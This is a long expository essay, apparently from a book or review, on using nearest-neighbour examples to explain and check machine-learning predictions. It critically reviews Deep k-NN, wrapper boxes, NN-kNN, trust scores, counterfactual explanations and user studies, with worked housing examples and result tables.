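pⱼ(x) = share of calibration examples whose count is at least α(x, j)

The method outputs the label with the largest pⱼ and calls that value the prediction's credibility. Its confidence is 1 minus the second-largest pⱼ.

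Suppose a network has three layers and k = 5, so each new house has 15 neighbours. For one house, 3 of the 5 neighbours are "high" at the first layer, 4 at the second and all 5 at the third. In total, 12 neighbours are "high" and 3 are "low", so α is 3 for "high" and 12 for "low". If 9 of 20 calibration houses have a count of at least 3, and only one has a count of at least 12, p is 0.45 for "high" and 0.05 for "low". The method outputs "high" with a credibility of 0.45 and a confidence of 0.95.

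Because pⱼ never rises with disagreement, the label with the most votes wins, apart from ties. The calibration set affects only the two scores. A credibility of 0.45 means that 45% of the calibration houses had at least as much disagreement about their true labels, not that the prediction has a 45% chance of being right. For inputs from the same population as the calibration set, credibility should average at least about 0.5, because a new input is equally likely to fall anywhere in the calibration houses' ranking.

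By that standard, the scores for unfamiliar images were very low. When Papernot and McDaniel gave letters to a network trained on handwritten digits, credibility averaged 6%, while the network's own top probability averaged 33%. For photographs of animals and vehicles given to a network trained on house numbers, the averages were 15% and 52%. The vote cost almost no accuracy on ordinary images:

| Task | Network | Deep k-NN |
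|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| House numbers | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| Traffic signs | 93.4% | 93.6% |

Digits and traffic signs have standard shapes, which probably helps the votes from early layers. First-layer neighbours did much worse in Yadav and Chaudhuri's experiment on CIFAR-10.

These experiments used k = 75 at each layer, so a four-layer network would consult 300 neighbours, far more than anyone would look through. In their main example of an explanation, Papernot and McDaniel show just ten. A standard image network had given the label "basketball" to a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, and the ten neighbours were basketball players, seven black and three white. But Papernot and McDaniel searched only the last hidden layer and only the predicted class, so these were not the neighbours a vote at every layer would use, and they could not have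 contradicted the label.

The neighbours also did not show whether the ball or the man's skin colour had produced the label. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped the ball out of the picture, the label changed to "racket", which suggests that the ball mattered. This evidence comes from altering the input and rerunning the network.

### Text, and a switch at low confidence

Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks with Nearest Neighbors*, applied the method to six text-classification tasks. Accuracy never fell by more than 0.4 percentage points. But on two of the tasks, which used film reviews and pairs of sentences, they found no neighbours a person could interpret. They also describe the stored labels as the network's own predictions, whereas Papernot and McDaniel use recorded labels.

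Wallace and colleagues measured each word's importance by deleting it and recording how far the share of neighbours with the predicted label fell. In phrases such as "talented and terribly charismatic", ordinary methods nearly always ranked "terribly" as the most negative word or close to it. With the neighbours' vote, its average rank was 7.9, which fits its meaning in these phrases much better. The reader is shown a list of important words, but not the neighbours.

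In *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020) used neighbours to make the prediction only when the network's confidence was low. They kept the network's label if its top probability exceeded a threshold τ, and otherwise used a k-NN model on the last layer that gave closer neighbours more weight. They tested this on deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. On a dataset that people had written to fool earlier models, accuracy rose from 47.2% to 48.5% for the language model BERT and from 44.4% to 47.9% for its successor RoBERTa. On the other three datasets, it rose by at most half a percentage point.

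With this switch, the neighbours determine the label for some inputs and not for others. BERT's threshold on the hardest collection was 0.95, so the neighbours produce the label when BERT's probability is 0.94. At 0.96 the network produces the label without using them, though the display may look identical.

Rajani and colleagues also tested whether the examples their search retrieved most often mattered to the network's training. Removing the top 10% of 1,666 training examples and retraining lowered BERT's accuracy by 4.6%, against 1.2% for removing the same number at random, a control that Yadav and Chaudhuri's deletions lacked. The comparison shows that frequently retrieved examples matter to the network's overall accuracy. It does not show that a particular prediction depends on its own neighbours, although Rajani and colleagues conclude that it does.

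### Wrapper boxes

Su, Li and Lease, in *Wrapper Boxes* (2024), drop the switch and use a single layer. They fine-tune a language model as usual, compute a representation of every training text at the layer just before the output, and fit a simple classifier, which they call a wrapper box, to those representations. They try k-NN with k = 5, a decision tree, and L-means. The decision tree labels a text by a vote among the training examples that reach the same leaf. L-means groups the training examples into as many clusters as there are labels and gives each new text the majority label of the cluster with the nearest centre.

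They tested the wrappers on two datasets. ToxiGen contains 9,900 statements that people rated as toxic or harmless, and e-SNLI contains about 569,000 sentence pairs for the three-way task that Rajani and colleagues used. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset and language model | Original | k-NN | Tree | L-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen, BART-large | 80.9 | 81.6 | 81.2 | 79.9 |
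| ToxiGen, DeBERTa-large | 82.8 | 83.7 | 82.6 | 82.2 |
| ToxiGen, Flan-T5-large | 81.4 | 81.4 | 81.3 | 81.2 |
| e-SNLI, BART-large | 90.3 | 90.4 | 89.4 | 87.5 |
| e-SNLI, DeBERTa-large | 91.8 | 91.0 | 91.9 | 90.9 |
| e-SNLI, Flan-T5-large | 90.9 | 90.2 | 90.9 | 90.7 |

Su and colleagues conclude that the wrappers perform about as well as the original models, which is fair for accuracy but not for every kind of error. With DeBERTa on ToxiGen, the k-NN wrapper was slightly more accurate than the original because it raised fewer false alarms, but it caught only 68.3% of the toxic statements, compared with 73.9% for the original. A moderator who cares most about missed abuse would prefer the original.

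They also rely on most differences not being statistically significant. ToxiGen has only 940 test statements, so two accuracies had to differ by about 3.5 percentage points to count as significant, and the test could easily miss a real difference. On the e-SNLI test set, which is ten times as large, 13 differences in accuracy and related measures were significant, and all favoured the original model. Su and colleagues count these among 48 comparisons, though their table contains 36. Most of the losses are small, and a user might never notice them.

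A further experiment used four larger language models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no fine-tuning. The wrappers clearly outperformed the models' own answers, but only the wrappers had learned from labelled examples. To get good results, Su and colleagues first had to train a logistic regression on the representations and give its scores to the wrappers. For ToxiGen the score is a single number, so two statements count as neighbours if the regression gives them similar toxicity scores, even if they are about different things.

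Su and colleagues say that their examples faithfully explain how the wrapper reached its label, "*not* the original neural model", which they make no attempt to approximate. Because a wrapper box is a new classifier, one fitted this year can't give the reasons for a network's valuation of a house last year. It can only value the house again, perhaps differently. The error rates of DeBERTa and its k-NN wrapper on ToxiGen add up to 33.5%, so judging by accuracy alone, they could disagree on up to about a third of the statements.

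### How many examples to show

Even when a prediction is computed from the neighbours, the explanation can be unfaithful, because it may leave some of them out. In Su and colleagues' description, the model uses n training examples to make a prediction and shows m of them. They measure faithfulness by how many of the examples used are shown, and simplicity by how small m is.

| Consulted (n) | Shown (m) | Accuracy | Faithfulness | Simplicity |
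|---|---|---|---|---|
| all relevant examples | all of them | high | high | low |
| all relevant examples | a few | high | low | high |
| a few | all of them | may be lower | high | high |

Suppose k = 5 and the neighbours, from nearest to farthest, are "low", "low", "high", "high" and "high". The output is "high", but a display of the two nearest would show two "low" houses. Su and colleagues suggest showing the nearest examples whose majority matches the output. That removes the apparent contradiction but hides from the owner that the two most similar houses were "low". Such a display always supports the output, so the owner can't use it to spot a doubtful one. Showing all five neighbours would be better.

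The conflict was mild for k-NN in these experiments, because values of k from 1 to 9 gave similar accuracy and five short statements are easy to read. It is severe for L-means. On ToxiGen with DeBERTa, one cluster held 1,671 toxic and 129 harmless statements, and the other held 26 toxic and 5,154 harmless ones. The cluster centres are averages that no one can read, although Su and colleagues describe the method as reducing the training set to two or three examples. A complete explanation of one label would list all 1,800 or 5,180 statements in its cluster.

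### Contesting a label

An owner who thinks a valuation rests on bad records might ask which records would have to be removed to change the label. This is easy to calculate for a k-NN model. The software deletes the nearest example that supports the output, recounts the vote among the new k nearest, and repeats until the label changes. Su and colleagues found a set of examples whose removal changed the label for every test input in both datasets. Two earlier algorithms, designed for logistic regression, succeeded for about 27% of the ToxiGen statements and under 1% of the e-SNLI pairs.

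The perfect score follows from how k-NN works, since deleting enough supporters must eventually give another label the majority. The set sizes are more informative. With k = 5, the median was 211 statements for ToxiGen and 77.5 pairs for e-SNLI. So even when the neighbours make the prediction, deleting the five on display would usually not change it, because five more with the same label would take their place.

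Correcting labels has a much stronger effect than deleting records, since three corrections are enough to flip even a unanimous vote of five.

Deletion is also incomplete, because the language model was trained on all of these texts and the test doesn't change its representations. A deleted statement no longer contributes to the vote, but it still influences which other statements count as similar. Su and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

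One way round it is to use a network that someone else trained on other data. *Towards flexible perception with visual memory* (2024) classifies images by nearest neighbours on the representations of a fixed, pretrained network, so adding labelled images to the store requires no training. Deleting an image removes its whole effect, unless the pretrained network also learned from it. This approach can be quite accurate. In *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025), k-NN on pretrained image representations matched EfficientNetV2, a strong network trained on labels, but was less accurate than two stronger ones.

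### Learning the distance and the vote together

A network trained with a linear output layer may not arrange its examples in the best way for a vote among neighbours. In *GraphNNK* (2026), a neighbour-based classifier for graphs generally did worse than the network's usual output layer when both used the representations from the end of training. Ye, Leake and colleagues address this mismatch in *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor* (2025) by building the neighbour search into the network, as a model called NN-kNN, and training everything together.

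In NN-kNN each stored case c has a radius b_c, and its influence on a new input q depends on their weighted distance D(q, c):

activation = σ( (8/B) · (b_c − D(q, c)) − 4 ), where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a))

Every radius starts at B, the average distance between a case and its k-th nearest neighbour. With B = 2 and the radius still at 2, a case's activation falls from 0.98 at distance 0 to 0.88 at 0.5, 0.50 at 1, 0.12 at 1.5 and 0.02 at 2. The model multiplies each activation by a weight for that case, adds up the results for each label, and outputs the label with the largest total. The number of cases that noticeably affect the result therefore varies. A house unlike any stored one produces only tiny activations, which can serve as a warning, but the model still outputs a label.

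Training adjusts the radii, the case weights and the feature weights inside D. To reduce the number of parameters, each case's feature weights are a mixture of a few shared sets, in proportions specific to that case. With four shared sets and 128 features, each case needs 4 proportions instead of 128 separate weights.

Two synthetic datasets with striped classes show why this flexibility helps. Each point has two features, x and y. In the simpler dataset, only x matters, and the two classes alternate as x increases. In the other, x determines the class when x is below 100, and y determines it otherwise. The table gives accuracy for the better of two starting radii.

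| Model | Only x matters | x or y matters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, four hidden layers | 0.782 | 0.673 |
| NN-kNN, one shared set of weights | 0.945 | 0.764 |
| NN-kNN, four shared sets | 0.982 | 0.932 |

The model can learn one set of weights that ignores y everywhere, which is enough for the simpler dataset. The other dataset needs at least two sets, and Ye and colleagues report that with two or more the model learned one that ignores x and another that ignores y. The datasets have only 110 and 220 points, so the ordinary network's failure shows that stripes are hard to learn from few examples, not that networks can't represent them. The gap on the second dataset also means that NN-kNN must disagree with the ordinary network on at least 26% of points, so its neighbours would explain that network poorly.

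On real images the two were nearly equal. NN-kNN scored 0.688 on CIFAR-10 and 0.867 on photographs of house numbers, against 0.689 and 0.875 for an ordinary network with the same early layers. These networks are very small, and standard ones are far more accurate on CIFAR-10. Ye and colleagues also used test accuracy to decide when to stop training, which makes all the scores somewhat too high.

To save computation, NN-kNN compared each image with a sample of 500 stored cases, out of 50,000 training images for CIFAR-10. The displayed neighbours are the ones the model used, but the sample may have left out a much closer image. Ye and colleagues did not formally evaluate whether people understand the explanations, leaving that to future work.

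### What the representation still hides

In all these systems, anyone can recount the vote, but they can't check why these examples were the nearest. That depends on the representation, which still comes from an opaque network. If the network places a fence among space heaters, a k-NN model using its representations will also output "space heater". The display will record the vote accurately, but the mistake will come from layers that the display doesn't cover.

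Su and colleagues recognise that people may not see why the model treats two texts as similar. They read the nearest e-SNLI pairs themselves and judged that these often called for the same reasoning as the input. Wallace and colleagues had earlier found nothing interpretable in SNLI, the dataset from which e-SNLI derives. Better representations in the newer language model may explain the difference, but both findings are the researchers' own impressions, and neither group tested readers.

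### Whether k-NN is itself easy to understand

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) defends the usual view that k-NN is interpretable because the stored examples fully determine each prediction and the distance formula directly shows each feature's influence. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026) reply in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* that this is too simple when examples have hundreds or thousands of features, because seeing the neighbours doesn't tell a reader which features made them the nearest.

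They propose two kinds of answer. A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values guarantee the label whatever values the other features take, and a counterfactual is a small change that flips the label. In the first housing table with k = 1, the new house at (3, 3) is "high" because its nearest neighbour is the "high" house A at (3, 4). If its floor area drops below 2.5 units, or 100 square metres, the "low" house B at (2, 2) becomes the nearest and the label flips. Removing one bedroom also flips it, so neither feature is a sufficient reason by itself. A reader can work this out by comparing two houses on two features.

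With images, finding what would change a prediction takes a computer. In one of Barceló and colleagues' examples, a k-NN model with k = 1 correctly labels a handwritten 4, and changing its output to "9" requires altering at least 13 of the 784 pixels. They prove that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem. Finding the nearest counterfactual is manageable with Euclidean distance and a fixed k, but NP-hard when distance is the number of yes-or-no features that differ. For k = 1, standard solvers still handled hundreds of features and thousands of examples in under two minutes.

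*Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* takes another route and rewrites the k-NN model as an equivalent three-layer network, so that methods for explaining networks can be applied to it. The network's output simplifies to

g(x) = (distance to the q-th nearest "low" example)² − (distance to the q-th nearest "high" example)²

with q = (k + 1)/2. It is positive exactly when the vote is "high". For the house at (3, 3) and k = 1, g is 2 − 1 = 1. With k = 3, q is 2, and g is 4 − 10 = −6, which matches the "low" vote in the first table.

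The method then divides g among the features. In one of its settings, with k = 1, floor area gets (3 − 2)² − (3 − 3)² = 1 and the number of bedrooms gets (3 − 2)² − (3 − 4)² = 0, yet removing a bedroom flips the label. A feature's share of the score therefore doesn't show whether changing that feature would change the label, as Shanklin and colleagues also found with the lender's notices.

Both approaches give answers in terms of the features the distance uses. If the k-NN model runs on a learned representation, a counterfactual might be that the 57th number in that representation should fall by 0.3, which a house owner couldn't interpret. To express that change in square metres or bedrooms, someone has to explain how the network's layers compute the number from the house.

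## Neighbours as evidence that an output is right

An owner may only want to know whether the label "high" is right, not how the network arrived at it. If the most similar houses in the records really were valuable, that is a reason to believe the label, even though the network never compared houses.

Decades ago, researchers on expert systems distinguished between describing how a program reached a conclusion and justifying that conclusion. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, recall this distinction and note that neighbours are reputed to justify decisions well, though they may not explain how the model works. Dodge has since argued that neighbours don't justify a decision either, and compares them to Willie Sutton's supposed reason for robbing banks: "That's where the money is." The answer is true, but it doesn't show that robbing banks is good. This comparison suits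 decisions that need a moral defence, such as refusing someone bail. But a house valuation is a factual claim, and the recorded values of similar houses can be evidence for it.

The similarity assumption directly supports using neighbours as evidence that an output is right. The assumption is about the true labels of similar houses, and the conclusion that this house is probably "high" is also about a true label. The argument doesn't need a premise about how the target model treats neighbouring inputs, which the case for the surrogate needed but lacked.

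### What a neighbour's label is worth

Suppose 90% of a network's "high" outputs are right. Suppose also that the nearest stored house has the recorded label "high" in 80% of the cases where the output is right, and in 20% of the cases where it is wrong. By Bayes' rule,

P(right, given a "high" neighbour) = (0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 97%

P(right, given a "low" neighbour) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 69%

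A matching neighbour lowers the chance of error from 10% to 3%. A contradictory one raises it from 10% to 31%, which still leaves the output more likely right than wrong. The strength of the evidence depends on the gap between the 80% match rate for right outputs and the 20% rate for wrong ones, and the way the software finds the neighbour can narrow or eliminate that gap.

| How the software finds the neighbour | "High" neighbour when the output is right | "High" neighbour when it is wrong | Output right, given a match | Output right, given a mismatch |
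|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance independent of the network | 80% | 20% | 97% | 69% |
| Distance that shares some of the network's errors | 80% | 60% | 92% | 82% |
| Search among "high" houses only | 100% | 100% | 90% | cannot happen |

In the last row, the neighbour's label is certain in advance, so seeing it leaves the probability at 90%. Labelling the neighbours with the network's own outputs has much the same effect.

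The middle row is the likely case when the distance comes from the network's own representations. A network that mistakes a fence for a space heater has probably placed the fence near some heaters. In Caicedo and colleagues' example, however, a search on the plain representations still returned two fences, which gave some warning of the mistake.

When all the neighbours come from the predicted class, only their resemblance to the input can be evidence about the output. If the closest "high" house is a mansion and the new house is a cottage, the owner has a reason to doubt the output. She has to notice the difference herself, because every neighbour has the predicted label.

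This kind of evidence can come from outside the training data. Any houses with reliable labels will do, including ones sold after the network was trained. This partly answers another of Dodge's objections, that neighbour explanations require access to training data and permission to show it. A company that can't disclose its customers' records could use public sales instead.

### The trust score

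The credibility score in Deep k-NN measures how well the neighbours support a label, but it belongs to a classifier that already uses them. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, propose a measure that works with any classifier:

trust score = (distance to the nearest example of any other class) / (distance to the nearest example of the predicted class)

In the first housing table, the house at (3, 3) is 1.00 from the nearest "high" house and 1.41 from the nearest "low" one. The linear classifier's output, "high", therefore has a trust score of 1.41, and "low" would have scored 0.71. A score above 1 means a k-NN model with k = 1 gives the same label as the classifier, so the score measures the degree of agreement with a surrogate that uses recorded labels.

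One mislabelled house could distort this ratio. If someone had wrongly recorded a house at (3, 3.1) as "low", the score for "high" would drop to 0.1. The method therefore first discards a fixed share of each class, choosing the examples whose tenth-nearest neighbour in the same class is farthest away. It would discard the mislabelled house if few other "low" houses were nearby.

Jiang and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a sufficiently high score means that the classifier gives the same label as the best possible classifier, and a sufficiently low score means that it doesn't. Their main premise is a version of the similarity assumption: if an input is closer to the dense region of one class than to that of another by a certain proportion, the closer class is more probable. The result holds for every classifier at once, however each one works, but it doesn't guarantee a correct output.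 Where the records omit something important, such as the state of the roof, even the best classifier is often wrong, and a high score means only that the output was a reasonable guess.

They tested the trust score on five benchmark datasets with relatively few features, using neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. They ranked the outputs by trust score and checked how many of the highest were right and how many of the lowest were wrong. The trust score consistently did better than the classifier's own confidence. It also did better than a ratio of the distances to the two nearest classes that ignored the classifier's output. On a dataset of digits, its advantage over confidence shrank as further training made the network more accurate.

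On larger image collections, the trust score offered little or no improvement over the network's confidence, and Jiang and colleagues call the result for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, essentially negative. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020) attributes this to distances losing their meaning in high dimensions. That may be part of the reason, but compressing a layer's output to 20 dimensions made little difference. Another possible reason is that the distances for these images were computed from the network's own layers, so the score probably shared some of the network's mistakes.

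Later tests on medical images were also disappointing. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared nine confidence scores on six image collections. One measure was the probability that a random correct output scores higher than a random wrong one. No method consistently beat the simplest score, the probability that the network gives to its own label. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) also found this score the best overall in a broad comparison of image classifiers.

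The trust score did well on four of the medical collections and clearly worse on the other two, which contained kidney cells and chest X-rays. When Bernhardt and colleagues plotted the networks' representations in two dimensions, the classes looked less well separated for those two. Under the similarity assumption, we would expect the score to fail there, because an image's closest neighbours often belong to another class.

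A neighbour-based score that detects errors less well than the network's confidence can still improve detection when the two are combined. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) combines the classifier's probabilities with the input's similarity to its nearest neighbours in every class. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) adds a measure of similarity between images to the confidence of models that label photographs by matching them with text. This improved error detection with each of the three image networks used to measure distance. The version using DINOv2, a separately trained network, did best, beating the strongest rival method by an average of 4.78% on the measure described above. This result is consistent with the argument for measuring distance with an independent network, though DINOv2 may simply be a better image network than the other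 two.

### Neighbours that contradict the output

The best-known contradictions come from Dodge and colleagues' study of reoffending. They trained a logistic regression on 4,222 defendants from a county in Florida, using race, age group, type of charge, number of previous convictions and whether the person had juvenile convictions. The categories allow only 200 combinations, so most new defendants had exact matches in the training data. The explanation gave the number of matches and the share that had the predicted label.

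That share was below half in 16% of test cases, which Dodge and colleagues call self-refuting, and between 45% and 55% in another 24%. They treat these figures as signs of unsoundness, but the figures are informative evidence about the defendant. The classifier was right only about 67% of the time, and an explanation that supported every output would have hidden this.

A contradiction is stronger evidence against the output when there are more matches. If 40 of 100 identical people had the predicted label, the share is 40% with a typical sampling error of 5 percentage points, so the output is probably more likely wrong than right. If two of five did, the share is still 40%, but the sampling error is 22 points, so the classifier may be the better guide.

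Participants understood this. One called a prediction unfair because it rested on a comparison with only 22 people, of whom barely more than half had reoffended. Dodge and colleagues report this complaint as a reason for the explanation's low ratings, but it was sensible, because such a narrow majority among so few matches is weak evidence for a "reoffend" label.

The study also included defendants whose predicted label would have changed if their race had been different. The classifier's confidence in these predictions averaged 52%. Participants rated these predictions as less fair than the others. The difference was larger with neighbour explanations than with a list of feature weights, though the comparison between the two explanation types was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The neighbours may therefore have helped people recognise doubtful cases.

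Dodge objects that neighbours are weak evidence for the strong claim that a system is fit for its purpose. Three similar houses can't establish that, and a test of the system's accuracy on new houses would be far better evidence. But neighbours can raise or lower the probability that one particular valuation is right, which is a much more modest claim, just as they would for a surveyor's valuation.

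### Whether people find neighbours fair

Dodge reports that Keane and Kenny examined 1,102 papers on explanation by example and found fewer than five with adequate user tests. Two of the most cited studies asked people about fairness, not about whether the outputs were right.

In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) invented cases in which a computer had, for example, refused someone a loan, a promotion or a cheap insurance premium. They wrote four kinds of explanation for these decisions. The neighbour explanation described one similar person from a past case. The others gave the influence of each factor, the changes that would have reversed the decision, or statistics for people in the same groups.

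In an experiment with 325 people, each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation or none, and the kind made little difference. Another 65 people saw all four kinds for the same decision. They consistently rated neighbours lower than the explanation based on changes, both for the fairness of the process and for the choice of factors. People thus rated neighbours poorly mainly when they could compare them with other kinds of explanation.

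In a preliminary study with 19 people, one participant objected that a past employee's poor performance didn't mean the next candidate would also do badly. The objection is correct, because a single neighbour is weak evidence when the outcome depends so much on other things. Leake made a similar point about the study's insurance example.

Dodge and colleagues used the same four kinds of explanation with a real classifier. Each of 160 online workers saw one kind of explanation and rated the fairness of six predictions. Neighbours scored lower than feature weights (p = 0.06) and group statistics (p = 0.08), but only after adjusting for workers' prior attitudes, and neither difference reached the usual threshold of 0.05. This is weak support for Dodge's later summary that neighbours came out worst.

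Su and colleagues, whose wrapper boxes let the neighbours make the prediction, reply that none of the neighbour systems that users disliked gave faithful explanations. They are right about both studies, since one set of explanations was fictional and the other accompanied a logistic regression. But participants could not check faithfulness, so it could affect their ratings only by changing what they saw. It would have removed some of their complaints, but probably not most. If a vote among the identical people had produced the reoffending labels, the 16% of outright contradictions would have disappeared. The narrow majorities, the small numbers and one participant's doubt that anyone is really identical once you consider more things would have remained.

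### Whether neighbours help people to spot mistakes

Good evidence should make people more willing to accept right outputs than wrong ones. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) compared rules and examples as explanations of a system's advice on managing diabetes. Rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system, but neither type of explanation led to better decisions than no explanation. Both seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong, which damages the case for examples as evidence more than low fairness ratings do.

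*Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* shows that the choice of examples matters. In its experiment, 98 people judged a network's labels for 36 handwritten digits in the Kannada script. Half of the labels were wrong. With each digit, one group saw the three nearest training images of the predicted class. The other saw three images that were close to a typical member of that class in the parts of the image that matter most for recognising it.

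| | Nearest images | Typical images |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of wrong labels (1 to 5, higher means more correct) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Rating of right labels | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Correct judgements | 65% | 70% |
| Time per digit | 15.7 seconds | 12.9 seconds |

Every example had the predicted label, so participants could judge the output only by resemblance. The nearest images are a poor choice for this, because when a digit is misclassified, the search picks the members of the wrong class that look most like it. Typical images show what digits with that label normally look like, which someone who can't read the script needs to know. The formula that ranks the typical images doesn't include the digit under test, so as written it would select the same three for every digit with the same predicted label.

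The two groups did not differ significantly in their trust in the system. No participant saw neighbours from all classes or judged the digits without examples, so the experiment can't show whether ordinary neighbours helped.

Su and colleagues cite many studies that favour examples, and say that examples work especially well for images and text. One of the studies they cite tested neighbours that could contradict the output. In *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, Suresh, Lewis and colleagues (2022) asked 11 physicians and three medical students to classify heartbeats from electrocardiograms with a network's help. One display showed the 50 training heartbeats nearest to the one being classified in the network's last hidden layer, with their recorded labels and overlaid traces. The other showed the network's probability for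 its label and highlighted the parts of the trace that mattered most according to LIME. Each participant used both displays and saw eight right and four wrong predictions in each.

| | Highlighted trace and probability | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted | 64% | 70% |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 73% | 48% |

When participants saw the highlighted trace, they accepted wrong predictions more often than right ones. Half of them started to give the correct label, then convinced themselves of the network's wrong one. When they saw the neighbours, they often asked for more information about the patient instead of accepting a wrong prediction, especially when the overlaid traces varied a lot.

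They also considered more than the majority class among the neighbours. In one case most of the neighbours were normal heartbeats, but a participant noticed that the minority, from an abnormal class, resembled the new heartbeat more closely because they too lacked a small wave that normally precedes the main spike. The participant correctly chose the abnormal class. A display restricted to the predicted class would have left out the traces that the participant used to spot the mistake.

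The percentages are rough because the experiment had only 14 participants and four wrong predictions per display. It also had no condition without an explanation. In the neighbour condition, the prediction was the majority label of the 50 neighbours, so the display accurately reflected how the prediction was made, as Su and colleagues would want. The experiment therefore can't show whether contradictory neighbours would help as much when a separate network produces the label.

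The physicians could judge the evidence because they knew what heartbeats should look like, but some recorded labels still puzzled them. The annotators had also seen the heartbeats before and after each one, which were missing from both the network's input and the display. One participant guessed that the labels were probably correct but depended on missing information.
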